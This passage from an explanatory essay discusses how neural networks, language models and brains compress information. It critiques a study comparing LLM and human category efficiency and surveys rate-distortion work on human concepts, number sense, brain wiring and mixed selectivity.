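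For example, suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs, and its vectors have fully collapsed to one point per species. Someone then uses those vectors to predict the animals' weights. The cats weigh 3, 4 and 5 kg and the dogs 10, 20 and 30 kg. The best any decoder can do is answer 4 kg for every cat and 20 kg for every dog. These answers explain 66% of the variance in weight, because dogs are heavier than cats on average. The vectors still separate the species perfectly, but no decoder can recover from them which dog is the heaviest or any other weight difference within a species.

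Networks designed for regression often expand their input instead of compressing it. Pereg gives the example of a network that turns 30 input values into 1,000 activations, because it has to keep every difference that affects the output and discard only noise. Language models are also less likely than a classifier with a few labels to collapse different inputs together, because predicting text requires a very large number of distinctions.

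Even in a classifier, the collapse may be incomplete. Pereg notes that clusters with some remaining variation could still support regression. Suppose the vectors for the three dogs are ordered by weight along one direction, with differences of only 0.001. A decoder with access to the exact activations could magnify those differences to recover all three weights, but rounding the activations to two decimal places could erase the differences.

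## Human categories and brain activity

People also compress what they know. The word "bird" covers thousands of species and leaves out most of the differences between them, but people still know that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Psychologists call this typicality. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared human categories with the representations in more than 40 language models in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They concluded that models compress more efficiently than people, who give up some efficiency to keep finer distinctions.

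The human data come from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s, two of them by Eleanor Rosch. They cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds, with ratings of how good an example of its category each item is. For each item, the researchers took two kinds of vector: the static embedding, which the model looks up for a word before any processing, and the item's activations at each later layer while the model processed a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin."

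### Boundaries and typicality

Shani and colleagues tested whether the models group items as people do. They used k-means, which sorts points into K clusters so that each point lies close to its cluster's centre, and set K to the number of human categories. They then compared the two groupings by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The average score was about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and did as well as models 100 times larger.

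An appendix table gives much lower static scores for the separate datasets, none above 0.29. Some of its normalised scores are negative, which is impossible for that measure, so the table may contain errors. The agreement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

In OLMo-7B, most of this agreement appeared in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. After that it grew slowly, and the layer with the strongest agreement moved from near the end of the network towards the middle.

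The models did worse at matching human judgments of how typical an item is of its category. For each item, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated these similarities with people's ratings. With static embeddings, the correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT-large scored between 0.25 and 0.38, depending on the dataset. Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector, scored between 0.35 and 0.44. The layers that separated categories best tended to have even weaker correlations than the static embeddings.

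A low score means only that this particular similarity doesn't follow typicality. The model may still contain the information, which might lie along a direction that has little effect on the cosine. Word2Vec learned only from text and did fairly well, so text evidently contains clues to typicality, and it would be surprising if much larger models had picked up none of them. Training a linear readout on some categories and testing it on others would be a better way to check whether the information is there.

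### Scoring a set of categories

To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues gave each grouping C of the items X a score:

L = I(X;C) + β × spread

The first term, complexity, is the number of bits that an item's category conveys about which item it is. The spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category. A lower L is better, and β sets how much the spread counts. For n items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the complexity is

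I(X;C) = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ nᵢ log₂ nᵢ

Identifying one of four animals (a robin, a penguin, a salmon and a shark) takes 2 bits. If they are grouped into two pairs, knowing the pair leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the grouping's complexity is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The complexity is 0 bits for a single group of four, 0.81 bits for a group of three and a group of one, and 2 bits for four separate groups.

With β set to 1, the k-means clusters had a lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters (K) tested. In the researchers' interpretation, models are geared towards statistical compression, while human concepts stay "inefficient" because that helps with flexible reasoning.

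### How much of the gap is built in?

The spread depends on distances in the model's embedding space. K-means chooses its clusters to make those distances small, whereas the human categories were not fitted to the embeddings. A model might place the four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the penguin at 3, the salmon at 4 and the shark at 5. In the last column of the table, the penguin is at 1 instead, where a measure based on anatomy might place it.

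| Grouping | Complexity | L with penguin at 3 | L with penguin at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin, penguin / salmon, shark | 1 bit | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| robin / penguin, salmon, shark | 0.81 bits | 1.31 | 2.98 |

If the penguin is at 3, k-means picks the second grouping, and the human division into birds and fish looks inefficient. The human division is much better than the second grouping if the penguin is at 1. The human categories are the same in both cases, so how efficient they look depends on who supplies the distances.

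In some cases the human categories can't do better than k-means clusters. For a given number of groups, complexity is highest when the groups are equal in size. Rosch's 1973 data have 48 items in eight categories of six, so their complexity is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the maximum for eight groups, and eight k-means clusters can't have a higher complexity. If k-means finds the best solution, the clusters can't have a larger spread either, so they would do at least as well as the human categories even if the embeddings were random numbers.

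The result isn't guaranteed when K differs from the number of human categories, but those comparisons still use the model's distances. If researchers turned people's own similarity judgments into vectors and ran k-means on them, the clusters would probably score better than the human categories there too, so the method could make people look less efficient even when the distances come from people.

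The units are another difficulty, because L adds bits to squared distances. Halving the length of every embedding cuts the spread to a quarter without changing how the items are arranged. The formula does not put the embeddings on a common scale, and without one, β = 1 means something different for each model.

Shani and colleagues call their measures "one lens among many" and a proxy for human concepts. They list the focus on English, the human data, the choice of models and the lack of images as limitations, but not the overlap between the clustering method and the score. A fairer test would score both groupings on something neither was fitted to, such as the properties people list for each item. Until someone runs such a test, the lower L is poor evidence that people trade efficiency for nuance. This objection doesn't affect the typicality result, which doesn't use k-means.

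### Does efficient compression make a better model?

Shani and colleagues also compared L with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for 13 models. The correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. This seems to contradict the finding by Conklin and colleagues that models closer to optimal compression score higher on benchmarks.

The two results don't conflict, because they concern different quantities. Conklin's measure of optimality compares how much information activations carry about the next token with how much they carry about the current one. L measures how tightly a few hundred nouns cluster and doesn't account for prediction. The difference between a robin and a penguin helps predict the next token, so a model could keep that difference, which would increase its L, and still be close to optimal by Conklin's measure.

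Thirteen models is also a very small sample, and the 95% confidence interval around −0.20 runs from about −0.68 to 0.39. A lower L is better, so a link as strong as Conklin's would appear as −0.52, which is well inside that range.

### Human categories that come close to optimal

Other researchers have used nearly the same mathematics and concluded that human categories are efficient. Imel and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, also add complexity to β times a distortion, but they measure the distortion on the objects people saw and the labels people had to learn:

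distortion = α × error in predicting the label + (1 − α) × squared error in the features

In one experiment the researchers reanalysed, people learned to sort drawings of rocket ships that differed in their tail, wings, nose and porthole. The best version of the model explained 93% of the variance in people's average answers. It also reproduced a typicality effect, in which people are especially sure about a category's most typical ship even if they didn't see it during training. The model had only two adjustable numbers, α and β, but the researchers fitted them to the same answers. The drawings, which differed in only four features, were also far simpler than everyday categories such as furniture or birds.

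Evidence from natural languages points the same way. The complexity of a colour vocabulary is how much information its words carry about the colour a speaker has in mind, and its accuracy is how well a listener can work out that colour. Languages differ greatly in how many colour words they have, but their colour vocabularies tend to be nearly as accurate as possible for their complexity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) lists similar findings for names of containers and animals, personal pronouns, and grammatical markers of number and tense.

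A language with three colour words and a language with eleven can both be optimal, at different points on the curve that trades complexity against accuracy. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tested where language models end up on this curve. They started with random colour vocabularies and had models learn them and pass them on over many rounds, as generations of speakers do. The vocabularies became more efficient, as they do in similar experiments with people. But only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of complexity found in human languages, while the other leading models settled on simple vocabularies.

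In this task, many models compressed more than people did, which is part of what Shani and colleagues claim. The human vocabularies used more bits, but the extra bits made them more accurate, so they were not inefficient.

Limited capacity may also explain some human errors. In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on images of 1 to 50 black squares, with capacities between 50 and 5,000 nats. They estimate that about 511 nats are enough to record the position and size of every square in the fullest images. Although the autoencoders were not trained to count, a linear readout could estimate the number of squares from the compressed code. Its errors shrank steadily as capacity grew. Low-capacity models underestimated large numbers, much as people do when they see an image only briefly.

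Models with intermediate capacities covered the full range of human performance on a task that involved comparing two images. People who are worse at judging numbers might therefore have a tighter limit on how much they encode, though lapses of attention could produce similar scores.

### Random walks on brain networks

These studies infer compression from what people say and do. In *Compression supports low-dimensional representations of behavior across neural circuits*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for it in the brain's wiring. They used scans of 1,040 people aged 8 to 23 to map each person's cortex as a network of 360 regions linked by nerve fibres.

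They modelled a signal as a random walker that moves from region to region and is more likely to follow strong connections. A walker that happens to take the shortest path to its destination delivers the signal intact, while a longer route may corrupt it. Sending several walkers helps, because only one of them has to take the shortest path. If each does so with probability p, the number of walkers needed to reduce the chance of failure to D is

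r = log D / log(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, it takes 22 walkers to reduce the chance of failure to 10% and 66 to reduce it to 0.1%, the level Zhou and colleagues used in their main analysis. With p = 0.5, ten walkers are enough for 0.1%. They treat the number of walkers as the rate and the chance of failure as the distortion, so a part of the brain that needs fewer walkers for the same reliability counts as compressing more.

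This is a looser use of "rate-distortion function" than Shannon's, which gives the smallest rate in bits that any code can achieve. Sending the same signal repeatedly is only one possible code, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is inefficient. They calculate how easily signals take short routes through the brain, which amounts to compression only if one accepts the model.

The calculation does predict differences in the dimensionality of activity. The researchers grouped regions along a line that runs from areas for sensation and movement to areas for abstract thought, and measured each group's participation ratio during six minutes of rest. Groups that needed fewer walkers had lower-dimensional activity. The estimated effect was about 12 times its standard error (t = 12.13), but this may overstate the evidence, because the groups came from a window that slid along the line and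 neighbouring groups probably shared regions. Compression was highest at both ends of the line and lowest in the middle, among regions involved in attention.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether compression goes with a lower representational capacity. For the brain, they defined capacity as the number of behaviours, out of 24, that a database of over 10,000 imaging studies associates with a part of the cortex. Capacity correlated with the number of walkers at 0.53, so parts that compressed more tended to be associated with fewer behaviours. This correlation appears to be across 20 slices of the cortex, not across the 1,040 people, because the reported p-value of 0.016 is what 20 data points would give. With so few points, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.11 to 0.79.

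The database also shows where the brain is active, not how many distinctions that activity can represent. For example, a region that helps people concentrate may be active in almost every experiment without representing what any of them is about.

The researchers ran a second test on 20 recurrent neural networks, which process their input in steps and feed their activations back into themselves. Another team had trained these networks on 20 tasks involving memory and decisions. The researchers measured a unit's capacity as the variance of its activity across the trials of a task, and this variance had a correlation of 0.61 with the number of walkers. Variance is an imperfect substitute for information, as the examples in the section on PCA show. A unit with strong incoming connections might both attract more walkers and vary more, regardless of what it represents.

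### Why a brain might keep both kinds of code

Zhou and colleagues suggest that brains benefit from both high-dimensional activity, which makes it easier to tell situations apart, and compressed, low-dimensional activity, which makes it easier to apply old lessons to new situations.

Many neurons have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of features. This is useful because a linear readout can do less when each neuron responds to only one feature. Suppose one neuron's activity is 1 for red objects and 0 for others, and a second neuron does the same for round objects. The four kinds of object then lie at the corners of a square. There are 16 ways to sort them into two classes, and a linear readout with a cut-off can do 14 of them. The other two require separating objects that are red or round, but not both, from the rest.

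Now add a neuron that is active only for objects that are both red and round. The sum

red + round − 2 × both

is 1 for objects with exactly one of the two properties and 0 for the others, and all 16 ways of sorting become possible. The extra neuron adds no information, because the other two already determine its activity. It adds a dimension, which lets a simple reader do something that previously required a more powerful one.

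Too much mixing makes it harder to generalise. If each of the four kinds of object had its own neuron and no neuron responded to red in general, a reader that learned to recognise red balls would learn nothing about red boxes. If the code had a single direction for red, what the reader learned about red from balls would also apply to boxes.

An experiment with monkeys suggests that the extra dimensions matter for behaviour. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many neurons responded to combinations of aspects of the task. The activity was high-dimensional when the monkeys answered correctly, and its dimension collapsed when they made mistakes. Even then, the researchers could still decode which objects the monkeys had seen. The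 collapse might have caused the mistakes, or both might have had another cause, such as a lapse of attention.

Researchers can remove dimensions from an artificial network's activity and measure the effect on its performance. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes such a test on a recurrent network that controlled a moving agent, which earned rewards by stopping in the right place. The researchers let only the leading principal components of the network's activity vary. Four components were enough to keep track of the agent's location, but the agent performed worse. It needed 15 to earn over 99% of the rewards, and more than 35 when it moved at speeds not used in training.

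So fewer dimensions don't always help with new situations. The third component in this network seemed unimportant at the usual speeds and began to matter only when the speeds changed, like the coordinate in the bracket example that mattered only at greater depths.

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reviews evidence that activity in brain areas such as the motor cortex is concentrated in a few dimensions, each involving many neurons. Those dimensions may describe the recorded behaviour well but miss components the animal would need for other movements. Animals usually repeat a small set of movements in a recording session, so those components may hardly vary.
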